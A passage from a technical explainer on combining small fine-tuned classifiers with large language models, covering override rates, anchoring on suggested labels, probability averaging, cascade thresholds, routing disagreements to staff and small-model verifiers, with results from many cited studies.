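| MRPC | 84 of 6,000 | 82% | 36.4% | +0.90 | +0.27 |

Only MRPC is far off. On every task, the share of ChatGPT's changes that were right was much higher than ELECTRA's error rate, so ChatGPT was picking out doubtful labels rather than disagreeing at random.

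That skill helped little on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. ChatGPT alone was almost as accurate as ELECTRA there (81.82% against 82.66%), and it changed 15% of the labels, far more than on any other task. It corrected 220 errors but made 213 correct labels wrong, for a net gain of seven. Just over half of ChatGPT's changes were on QNLI and STS-B, where 52% were right, compared with 64% on the other six tasks.

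Llama 2's 0.50% figure can't explain its 2.24-point gain over ELECTRA in the doubtful MRPC result. Its QNLI numbers are consistent with each other, and they show that it made the results worse. It changed 71 labels, got 28 of them right, and ended up about half a point below ELECTRA.

### Errors that the large model leaves alone

Override accuracy leaves out the cases where the large model should have disagreed but didn't. On the six tasks in the table, ELECTRA made about 6,400 errors, and ChatGPT corrected fewer than 600 of them. Some of the remaining examples were surely too hard for ChatGPT as well.

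The Quora pairs in the MRPC tests allow a better estimate. ChatGPT alone scored 69.94% on these 3,000 pairs and ELECTRA scored 54.36%, so ChatGPT must have been right on at least 467 pairs that ELECTRA got wrong. With ELECTRA's label in the prompt, ChatGPT corrected at most 69 of ELECTRA's errors, even counting those on the other MRPC test set. So ChatGPT would have been right on about 400 or more of the pairs it got wrong if it had not seen ELECTRA's label.

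Whether the large model is right to follow the small one depends on which is better in the given case. The shop's classifier is the more accurate of its two models, so it is reasonable for the large model to copy it nearly always. On the Quora pairs, the same behaviour led to errors. The prompt looks the same in both situations, and the small model's confidence is the only part of it that might distinguish them.

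### Does the large model use the confidence score?

Xu and colleagues plotted RoBERTa's confidence on MRPC and found that GPT-3.5 mostly overrode RoBERTa when that confidence was low. Most of their individual examples fit this pattern. RoBERTa labelled a film-review sentence beginning "no screen fantasy-adventure in recent memory" negative with a confidence of 0.54, and GPT-3.5 correctly changed the label to positive. But GPT-3.5 also changed some correct labels when RoBERTa's confidence was low. RoBERTa correctly decided, with a confidence of 0.6, that "Without the discount, nobody would buy the stock" contradicts "Nobody would buy the stock if there was a discount", but GPT-3.5 decided that the second sentence follows from the first.

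But this pattern doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 was using RoBERTa's confidence scores. RoBERTa is wrong more often when its confidence is low, so a large model would probably disagree with it more in those cases even without the scores in its prompt. A peer reviewer asked Xu and colleagues to compare the overrides with and without the scores, which would help settle the question, and they agreed to add the comparison.

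Yang and colleagues present a similar plot, in which the accuracy of ChatGPT's final answers rises with ELECTRA's confidence. Because ChatGPT kept 97% of ELECTRA's labels, the plot would look much the same if ELECTRA's confidence had no effect on ChatGPT's answers. The plot mainly shows that ELECTRA was more often right when it was more confident.

Mojarradi and colleagues tested the effect of confidence scores more directly by removing them from the prompt. With Llama 3 8B and their best combinations of small models, performance fell on all five tasks, by between 0.3 points on SST-2 and 3.1 on CoLA. The comparison favours the full prompt, because they had chosen those combinations for performing well with confidence included. Beno found no benefit from confidence scores for GPT-4o-mini. Confidence scores probably help some large models a little, but the results don't support relying on them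 to prevent a large model from copying the small model's mistakes.

Confidence scores can't help when the small model is confidently wrong. If the shop's classifier labels the impeller message "delivery" with a confidence of 0.97, the score gives the large model one more reason to accept a wrong answer. In the SuperContext tests, ELECTRA's confidence was above 0.9 on most cases, even though they came from unfamiliar sources. Mojarradi and colleagues saw the same problem when they combined small models by voting. Weighting the votes by confidence did no better on average than counting them equally, because weak models could give wrong answers with very high confidence.

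A large model sometimes overrides a fairly confident label from the small model. One MRPC sentence pair involved two men charged over the same shootings. In one sentence the first man would testify at the second man's hearing, and in the other the roles were reversed. RoBERTa judged the sentences equivalent with a confidence of 0.82, and GPT-3.5 correctly overrode it.

### A test where the small model is usually wrong

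Xu and colleagues also tested SuperICL on ANLI, a dataset with the same three labels as MNLI. People wrote ANLI's examples over three rounds, trying to fool a language model but not another person. RoBERTa was among the models they tried to fool in the second and third rounds. The small model in the SuperICL test was a RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI, and the worked examples in the prompt also came from MNLI.

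| ANLI round | Cases | GPT-3.5 alone (%) | RoBERTa alone (%) | Together (%) | Change from GPT-3.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 59.50 | 41.60 | 56.10 | −3.40 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 52.40 | 27.40 | 42.70 | −9.70 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 52.58 | 24.58 | 44.17 | −8.41 |
| All | 3,200 | 54.69 | 30.78 | 47.44 | −7.25 |

RoBERTa did slightly worse than guessing, and adding its labels cost GPT-3.5 about 230 correct answers.

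GPT-3.5 got 533 more cases right than RoBERTa, so it must have overridden at least 533 of RoBERTa's labels, or 17% of them. On MNLI, it overrode well under 1%, according to the published count. It was evidently responding to something, whether lower confidence scores or plainly wrong labels, but it still didn't override often enough.

ANLI is a harsh test because it collects cases that models like RoBERTa get wrong. Ordinary customers don't write messages to trick a classifier, but someone who wants a refund the shop wouldn't normally give might. The large model would then be a weaker safeguard than it looks.

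The worked examples may have made matters worse. They came from RoBERTa's own training data, on which it is nearly always right, so they showed GPT-3.5 few of its mistakes. In Mojarradi and colleagues' medical test, the examples came from the new task instead, and Llama 3 could do better with ELECTRA's predictions than without them, even though most were wrong. A shop that starts selling aquarium equipment would therefore benefit from labeling a few aquarium messages and using those as its examples.

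### How models treat suggested answers

The same thing happens with suggestions that don't come from a classifier. People who see a suggested figure before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Evaluating Large Language Models through Role-Guide and Self-Reflection* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo for a similar effect, using 1,645 English grammar questions and 3,180 questions from the Chinese legal exam set JEC-QA.

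Their method, RoSe, uses one prompt with three steps. The model answers the question, reconsiders its answer, and then reconsiders again in light of a suggestion. The suggestion is either the true answer or a random letter. The prompt either states the suggestion without a source or attributes it to someone, such as a teacher, classmate, judge or lawyer. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy after the third step, except in the first row, which had no suggestion or third step.

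| Suggestion | Grammar: true answer (%) | Grammar: random letter (%) | Law: true answer (%) | Law: random letter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.59 | 91.59 | 33.64 | 33.64 |
| Bare statement | 97.37 | 87.22 | 77.13 | 34.68 |
| From a teacher or judge | 94.94 | 91.01 | 63.58 | 35.44 |
| From a classmate or lawyer | 93.73 | 90.67 | 52.46 | 38.77 |

GPT-4 relied on the suggestion far more in law, where it did badly alone, than in grammar, where it did well. That is sensible if the suggestions are good, but GPT-4 had no information about whether they were. The random letters seem harmless in law only because some were right by luck. If a quarter were right, GPT-4 must have answered only about 21% of questions correctly when the letter was wrong, compared with 34% with no suggestion.

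After a bare random suggestion on the legal questions, GPT-4 reported an average confidence of 94% but was right 35% of the time, so asking the model how sure it was would not have exposed the problem. The model can also reject a bad suggestion and still be wrong. In one grammar example, GPT-4 rejected a classmate's wrong answer and kept its own wrong answer, while its stated confidence rose from 90% to 99%.

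GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so the percentages may not carry over to current models. A random letter is also much less reliable than the prediction of most fine-tuned classifiers. One advantage over the SuperICL and SuperContext tests is that the researchers controlled whether the suggestion was right.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to change the wording. GPT-4 relied on a suggestion less when it was attributed to a person, and in law a lawyer had less influence than a judge. But weakening the influence of suggestions also reduces the benefit of good ones. In law, attributing the suggestion to a lawyer instead of stating it outright gained 4 points when the suggested letters were random and lost 25 when they were correct. The lawyer wording therefore helps overall only if fewer than about one suggestion in seven is the correct answer and the rest are random. Few classifiers in use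 are that bad, so weakening every suggestion usually does more harm than good.

The large model could instead answer first and see the small model's label afterwards. RoSe appears to do this, but its large model can see the whole prompt from the start, and Zhao and colleagues' results show that the suggestion affects even the first answer. GPT-4's step-one accuracy on the legal questions was 73.67% when the true answer appeared later in the prompt and 33.36% when it did not. An answer-first system therefore needs two separate calls, and the first must not contain the small model's label. Asawa and colleagues' tax adviser gave its advice after the large model's first answer and helped a lot, but they did not compare this with giving the advice at the start, so the effect of the order is unknown.

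The developer can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues show the large model the small model's answer only when the small model's confidence is above 0.6 (for multiple-choice questions), and describe it as a classmate's opinion that the large model may disregard. They removed this confidence-aware prompting in a test with DeepSeek r1-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters:

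| Dataset | Large model alone (%) | Without confidence-aware prompting (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 62.83 | 62.98 | 64.67 |
| ReClor | 71.2 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
| CSQA | 81.98 | 82.15 | 82.80 |
| MedMCQA | 62.43 | 62.54 | 63.35 |

Nearly all of the gain disappears without the confidence-aware prompt. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the version without it showed the large model every prediction from the small model or none, so withholding some predictions may be responsible for most of the gain or only part of it. The two models also improve each other over several rounds in their method, and removing the prompt made the small model worse as well.

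Their main comparison also supports this. LLaMA 3 70B alone answered 73.38% of the CSQA questions correctly. SuperICL, which shows it every prediction from the small model, lowered accuracy to 72.07%, RoSe lowered it to 72.81%, and Wang and colleagues' method raised it to 74.61%. The small model was right on only about 61% of these questions, so it makes sense to show its answers selectively. However, a threshold doesn't remove confident errors, so it would have left the 0.97 for "delivery" in the impeller prompt.

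Training the large model to judge suggestions is the most ambitious remedy, and it requires access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller open models on 18,598 GPT-4 responses in which GPT-4 kept or reached the right answer without losing confidence, whatever the suggestion. After training, the difference between Qwen-7B's accuracy when a teacher gave it true suggestions and its accuracy when the suggestions were random fell from 16.5 points to 4.6 on grammar topics related to the training data, and from 20.1 to 6.7 on other topics.

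Part of that improvement probably comes from Qwen getting better at grammar, which would make it less likely to copy suggestions. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy without suggestions from about 71% to 91% on the related topics. When the suggestions were always wrong, the fine-tuned model's accuracy still fell to about 81%.

Training a model to resist bad advice can also make it ignore good advice. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) tests this with suggested workflows, or outlines of how to do a task, on AIME mathematics competition problems and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Fine-tuning on misleading workflows greatly reduced the damage they did, but the models then made less use of good ones. A second stage of training, which rewarded only the final result, restored some of that use. On AIME, the effect of good workflows rose from −3.3 to +6.7 points, and the model still resisted misleading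 ones better than before any of this training. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a change of that size may reflect only a few problems. A workflow is also much longer than a label and gives the model more to check, so it is uncertain how well the same training would work on a line that contains only "delivery, 0.97".

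## How can a fixed rule combine the two models' answers?

If the large model answers without seeing the small model's answer, it can't copy the small model's mistakes. A rule chosen in advance must then combine the two answers, either by averaging the models' probabilities or by selecting one model's answer for each case.

### Averaging the probabilities

The simplest rule takes a weighted average of the two probabilities for each label:

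$$p = \alpha\, p_{\text{small}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{large}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the shop's two models give these probabilities for the message about the impeller:

| | Delivery | Repairs | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Large model | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Average, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Average, $\alpha$ = 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

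With equal weights, the message correctly goes to repairs, but with $\alpha$ at 0.9 it narrowly goes to delivery. Developers usually choose $\alpha$ by trying several values on labelled data they have set aside (validation data) and keeping the one that scores best.

For squared error, algebra gives the answer directly. Let $y$ be 1 if a label is correct and 0 if not. Then

$$(p-y)^2 = \alpha\,(p_{\text{small}}-y)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(p_{\text{large}}-y)^2 - \alpha(1-\alpha)\,(p_{\text{small}}-p_{\text{large}})^2$$

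The last term is the benefit of averaging, and it grows with the models' disagreement. Write $E_{\text{small}}$ and $E_{\text{large}}$ for the two models' mean squared errors and $D$ for the mean squared difference between their probabilities. The average beats the small model alone whenever $E_{\text{large}} - E_{\text{small}} < \alpha D$, and the best weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{E_{\text{large}} - E_{\text{small}}}{2D}$$

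If the errors are 0.10 and 0.14 and $D$ is 0.08, the best $\alpha$ is 0.75 and the combined error is 0.095. So a clearly worse model can still help a little if it disagrees enough with the better one.

Unequal calibration distorts the average because a model that overstates its confidence gets too much influence. For example, suppose a task has two labels and the models have equal weights. The small model assigns 0.99 to label A, but it is right only 85% of the time when it does so. The large model is well calibrated and assigns 0.90 to label B. The average for A is (0.99 + 0.10) / 2, or 0.545, so A wins. With a calibrated probability of 0.85 from the small model, the average would be 0.475, and B would win. Lowering $\alpha$ would fix this case but would also reduce the small model's influence where its confidence is justified. It is better to recalibrate each model on held-out labels before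 averaging.

If the large model returns only a word, the formula has to give that answer a probability of 1. With two labels, when the models disagree, the formula then picks the small model's answer only if the small model's confidence is above $1/(2\alpha)$, which is 0.625 when $\alpha$ is 0.8. If $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the small model can never change the large model's answer.

### A combination that looked useless in validation

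Schwartz (2026), in *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions*, averaged the answers of two models that detect hallucinations in descriptions of images. The task was to estimate the probability that each character in a description belongs to a false statement. The small model was a version of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 15,000 labelled examples. The large model had 397 billion parameters and no training on the task, and it listed the passages it classified as false. The score is a rank correlation with human annotations, where 1 means identical rankings of the characters and 0 means unrelated rankings.

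| $\alpha$ (weight of the small model) | Score on validation data |
|---|---|
| 0 (large model only) | 0.253 |
| 0.4 | 0.260 |
| 0.5 | 0.330 |
| 0.6 | 0.428 |
| 0.8 | 0.462 |
| 0.9 | 0.462 |
| 1 (small model only) | 0.457 |

The sharp change around 0.5 probably comes from the large model's all-or-nothing judgements. If it gives flagged passages a probability near 1 and everything else 0, then below 0.5 every flagged character ranks above every unflagged one, whatever the small model predicts.

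The scores barely change between 0.8 and 1. In the final version of the system, adding the large model raised the validation score from 0.467 to 0.470 and slightly lowered a second score that also counts the type of error. A developer with only these numbers could reasonably have dropped the large model.

On the competition's hidden test data, though, the small model scored 0.454, the large one 0.355 and the average about 0.485. (The paper gives the gain over the small model as 0.031 in one place and 0.033 in another. The larger figure matches the official entry, which took the best uploaded configuration for each language.)

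Schwartz suspects noisy labels. The validation data came from the same release as the training data, while the organisers prepared the test data separately. On the validation data, the large model scored no better than a system that never flags anything. Nobody has checked the labels, and Schwartz trained each configuration only once, so the explanation remains a guess. But it points to a general problem with choosing $\alpha$ on validation data, which usually share the quirks of the small model's training data. They therefore overstate how well the small model will do on cases from elsewhere and understate how useful the large one will be.

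### Averaging token by token

When the answer is text instead of a label, a program can combine the two models' probabilities for each next token. Mitchell and colleagues' emulated fine-tuning does this by applying to a large model the change that fine-tuning made in a small one. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the same calculation but also tests it on single tasks, which are closer to the shop's situation than general conversation is. The small model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the large one was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and no fine-tuning.

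| Task | Large, untuned | Small, fine-tuned | Combined | Large, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| GSM (arithmetic word problems) | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| CodexEval (Python functions) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

On trivia, the combined system did almost as well as a fine-tuned version of the large model. That makes sense if the large model remembers more facts and the small one has learned how to state them. On GSM, more than 99% of the combined system's solutions put the final answer after four hash signs, a convention that only the small model had learned.

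The combination did less well on programming. It scored 1.8 points higher than the small model on one test and 3.0 points lower on the other. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama as the large model, the combination scored lower than the small model on both. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining doesn't help once the small model has had extensive training on code.

*CombLM* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and Agirre, 2023) takes a plain average of two models' next-token probabilities. One model has 1.3 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, Enron emails or court opinions. The other is an untuned model from the same family with 30 billion parameters. The paper measures perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

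| | Amazon | Enron | Court opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, fine-tuned | 17.00 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| Large model | 20.37 | 5.53 | 6.50 |
| Equal weights | 15.88 | 3.47 | 4.92 |
| One fitted weight | 15.80 | 3.27 | 4.84 |
| Weight that depends on both models' certainty | 15.50 | 3.24 | 4.78 |

Weighting the two models equally gave worse results than the small model alone on the Enron emails, where the large model was much weaker. A small network that sets the weight for each token, based on how spread out each model's probabilities are, did better than the small model alone on all three collections.

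Ormazabal and colleagues also ran a control that most papers on this subject lack, repeating the Amazon test with a version of the small model that had not been fine-tuned. The combinations scored between 20.26 and 21.12, about the same as the large model's 20.37. Adding a second model made little difference by itself, so the gain came from what the small model had learned in fine-tuning.

The same method gained more in machine translation, where the two models were almost equally good. The fine-tuned small model averaged 53.4 on a measure of translation quality, and the large model averaged 53.6. Combining them with equal weights raised the average to 56.6, and fitting the weights added at most another 0.15. The choice of $\alpha$ matters much less when the two models are close in accuracy.

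Both methods need the large model's probabilities at every step and a token vocabulary shared by all the models. Most large models available only through a paid service fail at least one of these conditions, though Liu and colleagues adapted GPT-3.5 using only its five most likely tokens.

### A small model that rewrites the large one's answers

LMCor needs only the large model's text. The small model goes last and sees the large model's answers, unlike in methods where neither model sees the other's. SuperICL uses the opposite order. In *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) had a large model write five candidate answers to each input. They then fine-tuned T5, a text-generating model with 250 million parameters, to produce the correct output from the input and the candidates. T5 can pick a candidate, merge several or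 write something new.

The comparison model was the same T5, fine-tuned on the same examples without the candidates. The large model was Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters, except in translation, where it was a model with 2.9 billion. Each task is scored on its own scale, and higher is better.

| Task | Large model | T5 alone | T5 with candidates | Gain over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
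| Correcting grammar | 59.92 | 59.38 | 62.48 | +2.56 |
| Describing restaurants from data | 35.1 | 45.3 | 45.6 | +0.3 |
| Summarising news | 10.50 | 16.98 | 16.50 | −0.48 |
| Translating English to German | 17.32 | 23.32 | 25.15 | +1.83 |

The gains were largest where the large model was nearly as good as T5 or, in translation, where it did well on other measures of quality. In news summarisation, the candidates were so poor that they hurt the results.

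On restaurant descriptions, LMCor scored 45.6, while always picking the best of the large model's candidates would have scored only 37.1. LMCor can exceed that because it isn't limited to choosing among the candidates, but nearly all of its score comes from what T5 learned from the labels. On grammar, the benefit disappeared with a better large model. PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored 65.37 by itself and 65.16 after LMCor rewrote its answers, although Vernikos and colleagues had trained LMCor on the smaller PaLM's candidates and did not retrain it.

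### Where to set the threshold in a cascade

Averaging requires both models to answer every case, whereas a cascade runs the large model only when the small model's confidence is at or below a threshold $t$.

The right threshold depends on what errors and calls to the large model cost. Let $w$ be the cost of a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of a call. For a given message, let $q_{\text{small}}$ and $q_{\text{large}}$ be the chances that each model is right. Keeping the small model's answer has an expected cost of $(1-q_{\text{small}})\,w$, and handing the message on costs $(1-q_{\text{large}})\,w + c$. Handing on is therefore cheaper when

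$$q_{\text{large}} - q_{\text{small}} > \frac{c}{w}$$

If the small model is well calibrated, its confidence can stand in for $q_{\text{small}}$. If the large model is about equally accurate on every message, $q_{\text{large}}$ is a constant, and the rule becomes a threshold on the small model's confidence:

$$t = q_{\text{large}} - \frac{c}{w}$$

In practice the large model is usually worse on hard messages too, so it is safer to measure both models at each level of confidence. Suppose the shop does this for its 1,000 labelled messages:

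| Classifier's confidence | Messages | Classifier right | Large model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 600 | 576 | 504 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 168 | 155 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 120 | 72 | 87 |
| Below 0.5 | 80 | 34 | 54 |

The large model is better only on the bottom two rows. Suppose a call costs a tenth of a cent. If a misdirected message costs a dollar of staff time, the price of calls hardly matters, and the shop should choose the threshold that gives the fewest errors. But if the labels are used only for a monthly chart, an error might cost half a cent.

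| Threshold | Messages handed on | Accuracy | Total cost if an error costs $1 | Total cost if an error costs half a cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (classifier only) | 0 | 85.0% | $150.00 | $0.75 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 87.0% | $130.08 | $0.73 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 88.5% | $115.20 | $0.78 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 87.2% | $128.40 | $1.04 |
| Hand on everything | 1,000 | 80.0% | $201.00 | $2.00 |

The best threshold is 0.7 for serious errors and 0.5 for minor ones. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 costs more and lowers accuracy, because it sends the large model extra messages that the classifier handles better.

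### Walmart's cascade

Mathur and colleagues built a cascade of this kind for the Walmart survey. On that survey, RoBERTa alone had an F1 of 96 and GPT-3.5 alone had 83. When GPT-3.5 answered only the cases where RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5, F1 rose to 97.5, and GPT-3.5 cost 4.4% of what it would have cost for the whole set.

GPT-3.5 scores 13 points worse than RoBERTa overall, but it can still improve the result if it does better on the answers RoBERTa hands on. If the bill was proportional to the number of answers, RoBERTa handed on about 440 of the 10,000. A gain of 1.5 points is roughly 150 answers, treating F1 as if it were accuracy, so GPT-3.5 must have got about 150 more of those 440 right than RoBERTa did. For instance, if RoBERTa was right on 180 of them (41%), GPT-3.5 was right on 330 (75%), which is still below its usual level.

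Mathur and colleagues report only one threshold, 0.5, and don't explain how they chose it. If they picked it because it did best on the same 10,000 answers, the 97.5 figure slightly overstates how well the rule works. The study came out in October 2026 but used GPT-3.5, which was several generations old by then. A current model would probably correct more of the answers passed to it, except those that depend on Walmart's own filing conventions.

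The cascade costs slightly more than RoBERTa alone and makes fewer errors. This comparison matters more than the saving of more than 95% over classifying every answer with GPT-3.5, which Walmart would not have chosen because RoBERTa was more accurate. Classifying all 10,000 answers with GPT-3.5 cost $16 without examples in the prompt, $44 with three examples, and less than $10 when Mathur and colleagues put 20 answers in each prompt.

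### When low confidence is a poor reason to hand a case on

A threshold uses only the small model's confidence, but the cost calculation depends on the difference between the two models. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove that the best possible rule uses that difference to decide which cases to pass to the large model. They also show that a threshold does equally well if confidence ranks cases in the same order as the difference does, and they use image classifiers to demonstrate three situations where the order differs and the threshold fails.

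A threshold can work badly when the second model is good at only some cases. In the paper's example, the first model recognised all 1,000 categories of a standard image collection, while the second had been trained mainly on dogs. The threshold sent the second model every picture the first was unsure about, including those without dogs. The shop faces the same risk with messages that depend on unwritten conventions. The classifier may be only 55% sure whether a kettle that arrived cracked "the other day" falls within the two-day limit, but its guess may still be the best available, because the large model has no information about the limit.

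If staff have labelled some kinds of message almost at random, the classifier will rightly have low confidence in its answers for them. No other model can predict those labels either, so passing the messages on costs money and gains nothing. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the effect of such label noise by giving random labels to the training images in up to 25 of 100 categories. A rule that had learned not to pass these images on did better than a confidence threshold for the same number of calls to the larger model.

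The remaining situation is when later cases differ from the training data. The classifier's confidence may then be too high, so the cascade keeps its answer when it should have passed the case to the large model. If the classifier labels the impeller message "delivery" with a confidence of 0.97, the message never reaches the large model. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested a mild version of this, in which some categories were rare in training and common in the test. They left inputs that were entirely unfamiliar to later work, although Yang and colleagues most wanted a large model's help with those.

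The proposed remedy is to train a small extra model to predict, from the first model's probabilities, when the second would do better. Training it requires labelled cases that both models have answered. The extra model beat the threshold in all three situations but gained little in ordinary conditions. In one test, it fitted its training data closely but did badly on new images.

Kondadadi and Ortega (2026) tried something similar with text in *L2D-Clinical*. BioBERT, a BERT pretrained on biomedical papers, classified sentences by whether they described a harmful drug effect, and GPT-5-nano was the large model. Their extra model estimates the chance that BioBERT is wrong from BioBERT's probabilities, sentence length, and phrases such as "caused by", which usually mean BioBERT is right.

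| Method | F1 | Right, of 500 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano alone | 0.765 | 417 |
| BioBERT alone | 0.911 | 474 |
| Hand on 7% at random | 0.903 | 469 |
| Hand on when confidence is below 0.95 | 0.921 | 477 |
| Hand on when the extra model predicts an error (7%) | 0.928 | 479 |
| Perfect choice between the two | 0.945 | 484 |

Passing randomly chosen sentences to GPT-5-nano made the results worse, so the choice of sentences mattered. GPT-5-nano could help despite being much less accurate than BioBERT because it found 95% of the harmful effects, compared with BioBERT's 88%. But the learned rule got only two more sentences right than the simple threshold, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team with a few hundred spare labels would lose little by starting with a threshold.

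### Reranking the hard cases

A cascade can also use the small model to narrow the large model's choices. In *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models on at most 100 examples per label to find names, relations and events in sentences. When a small model's confidence was low, the large model received a multiple-choice question listing the small model's three most likely labels and "none of these". The question did not include the small model's confidence. The shortlist matters because one of the datasets has 168 labels.

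Only 0.5% to 10% of cases went to the large model. With InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, F1 rose by an average of 2.4 points over the small models alone. In event detection, GPT-4 received 1.6% of cases and raised F1 on them from 31.1 to 57.9. Reranking the labels with another small model did not produce comparable gains, so adding a second model does not by itself explain the improvement.

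Selecting the hard cases was essential. Ma and colleagues removed the parts of their system one after another, with GPT-4 as the large model:

| | Names | Relations | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models only | 62.6 | 74.1 | 66.5 |
| Full system | 63.6 | 75.9 | 67.8 |
| No worked examples or explanations | 63.0 | 74.9 | 66.6 |
| Also no shortlist | 62.4 | 73.8 | 66.5 |
| Also every case sent to GPT-4 | 12.5 | 59.9 | 5.4 |

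GPT-4's false positives caused the collapse in the last row. Most words in a sentence don't name an event, and the events data had 38 of these negatives for every positive. The small model rejects nearly all of them with high confidence. GPT-4 labeled too many of them as events, so its false positives far outnumbered its correct detections. Among the low-confidence cases, there were only 1.4 negatives for every positive, so this tendency did much less harm.

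In the fourth row, GPT-4 had no shortlist or worked examples, and it added nothing to the small models even on the hard cases. The threshold prevented harm, but the gain depended on how the question was put to the large model.

### Saving money and reducing errors are different aims

Many cascades are designed to match the large model's performance for less money. A cascade also makes answers more reliable only if it outperforms the better of its two models.

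*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) describes a cascade for marking students' work that saves money and time but doesn't make the marks more accurate than the large model's. It uses the cheapest threshold that keeps chance-corrected agreement within 0.02 of the large model's. With two Claude models, this cut costs by 76% and the typical waiting time by 61%.

Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Collaborative System of Large and Small Models for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, report savings and a slight gain. Their small BERT-based model classifies the speaker in a video clip as positive or negative. When it is uncertain, the system passes the clip to a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on the same task. If the large model is also uncertain but the two agree, the system averages their scores, giving more weight to the more certain model.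 If they disagree, the system gives the large model both predictions and runs it again. Each model's uncertainty threshold is halfway between its average uncertainty on validation clips it got right and on those it got wrong.

| Dataset | Small model (%) | Large model (%) | Cascade (%) | Running time compared with the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSI | 86.1 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 33% |
| MOSEI | 86.3 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 57% |
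| SIMS | 80.5 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 55% |

The gains over the better model are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 points. On MOSEI, the small model alone was as good as anything else and took less than 1% of the time. The cascade was also worse than the large model at judging how positive or negative a speaker was, because Han and colleagues set its thresholds only by whether it correctly labelled the speaker positive or negative. A cascade protects performance on the measure used to set its thresholds, so the shop would have the same problem if it tuned a threshold on overall accuracy and then relied on the system to spot rare safety hazards.

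*AutoRelAnnotator* (2026) describes a cascade of models that judges whether search advertisements are relevant. The paper attributes the system's gains in accuracy to fine-tuning every model and its savings to the cascade itself. The system also recalibrates confidence separately for each label, which makes sense when a classifier is, for example, reliable on "delivery" but overconfident on "refunds".

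The more expensive model isn't always more accurate. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters got 91% of a set of common-sense questions right, and one with 72 billion got 83%. A cascade that assumed the larger model was more accurate would cost more to run and get fewer questions right.

### Sending disagreements to a person

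The shop can also accept a label when the two models agree on it, and have a member of staff read the message and choose the label when they disagree.

In the shop's four-way table, exactly one model is right on 210 messages and both are wrong on 70. Suppose they give different wrong labels on 20 of those 70. Staff then read the 230 messages on which the models disagree, and if they label them all correctly, accuracy rises from the classifier's 85% to 95%. The other 50 errors go unnoticed because both models chose the same wrong label.

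Kondadadi and Ortega's results allow the same calculation with real models. BioBERT made 26 errors on the 500 sentences and GPT-5-nano made 83. Both were wrong on 16, so they disagreed on 77. A person who read those 77 sentences would correct 10 of BioBERT's 26 errors. The sentences on which the models agreed would be 96.2% right, compared with 94.8% for BioBERT on everything. That is a modest improvement for reading 15% of the sentences, and most of BioBERT's mistakes would remain. (Kondadadi and Ortega also report that both models failed on 19 of 36 remaining errors. Those counts don't match their accuracy figures, but they suggest a similar share.)

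The large model can also act as the reviewer. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists ELM, in which several small models vote on the contents of a pathology report and GPT-4 checks the result.

Before adopting the disagreement rule, the shop should compare it with having staff read the messages on which the classifier is least confident. With the invented numbers above, reading the 230 least confident messages would fix about 100 errors, as many as the disagreement rule, without using a large model. The two rules find different errors, however. Disagreement can expose a wrong label that the classifier gave with a confidence of 0.97, which the low-confidence rule would miss. Neither rule catches a confident mistake that both models make, so the shop would also need to check a random sample of the messages on which the models agree.

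## Can a small model check what a large model has written?

The shop's staff can't read every reply the large model writes to customers. Comparing two models' replies is also harder than comparing their labels, because two correct replies can be worded quite differently. A verifier suits this job better than comparison does, because it judges a single finished reply, often against a source document.

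Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number takes a long search, but one multiplication confirms them. When a customer wants to return a pump, the large model has to interpret her message, find the relevant rule and explain it. If it writes "You have 60 days to return the pump", a verifier can detect the error by comparing just that sentence with the paragraph about returns, which allows 30 days.

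This advantage shrinks when there is no document or calculation to check the answer against. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that language models asked to check a solution tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. When these models rejected correct solutions to hard problems, their own working contained a mistake 39.1% of the time.

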